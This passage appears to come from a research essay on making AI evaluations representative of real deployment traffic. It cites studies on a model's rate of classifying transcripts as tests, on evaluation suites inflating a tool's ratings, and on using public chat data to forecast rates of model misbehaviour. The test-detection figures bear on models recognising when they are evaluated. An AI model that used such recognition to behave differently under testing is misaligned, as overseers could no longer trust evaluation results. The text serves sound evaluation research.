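A developer can bring P closer to Q by building the evaluation from real traffic. GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of the transcripts as tests in the deployment that Williams and colleagues simulated from old conversations, compared with 5.38% in production. The samples contained about 224,000 and 300,000 transcripts. If the transcripts were independent, the difference of 0.26 percentage points would be about four standard errors, and an equality test would reject. But the share of transcripts that did not look like tests was 94.88% in the simulation and 94.62% in production, a relative drop of 0.3%, so a test of this feature with a tolerance of 1% would raise no alarm. The similarity doesn't show that the conversations match in other respects.

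Levit and colleagues measured the benefit for a tool that creates Excel files. Their score is 1 if the evaluation has the same shares of each characteristic as real use, and 0 if it is no closer than a random reshuffling of those shares. An older suite, which employees had built by hand to cover the product's functions, scored 0.284. A synthetic set generated from the recorded shares, with the links between characteristics preserved, scored 0.917. The tool's accuracy rating was 3.71 out of 5 on synthetic data aligned with real use and 4.29 on the older suite. Its reliability ratings were 3.44 and 3.85. Judging by these ratings, which a language model gave, the older suite had made the tool look better than it was.

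Outside researchers have no access to private traffic, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested WildChat as a substitute. They had five OpenAI models regenerate the last reply in about 100,000 conversations and compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour with those in production. The forecasts were off by a factor of roughly three on average for the three most recent models, and 95% of all forecasts were within a factor of 11. Errors were about 37 times as large for the six categories most closely tied to agents as for the others. WildChat contains little agentic use. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

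Even a developer's data on its own traffic are usually incomplete. Williams and colleagues left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from business customers, API users, and people who had not agreed to the use of their data. Relative to an evaluation built from the remaining conversations, the omitted traffic is contamination in Huber's sense. If it made up 30% of a service's traffic, ε\* for the whole service could be as high as 0.30 on the first day, though it would be lower if the omitted conversations resembled the others. The operator can avoid this by monitoring only the kinds of traffic that the evaluation covers, but then the result applies only to those.

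Evaluations built from traffic cannot replace adversarial ones. As Williams and colleagues point out, a simulation of a million conversations will probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million. A developer therefore needs both, but only the evaluation built from traffic can serve as P in a tolerance test.
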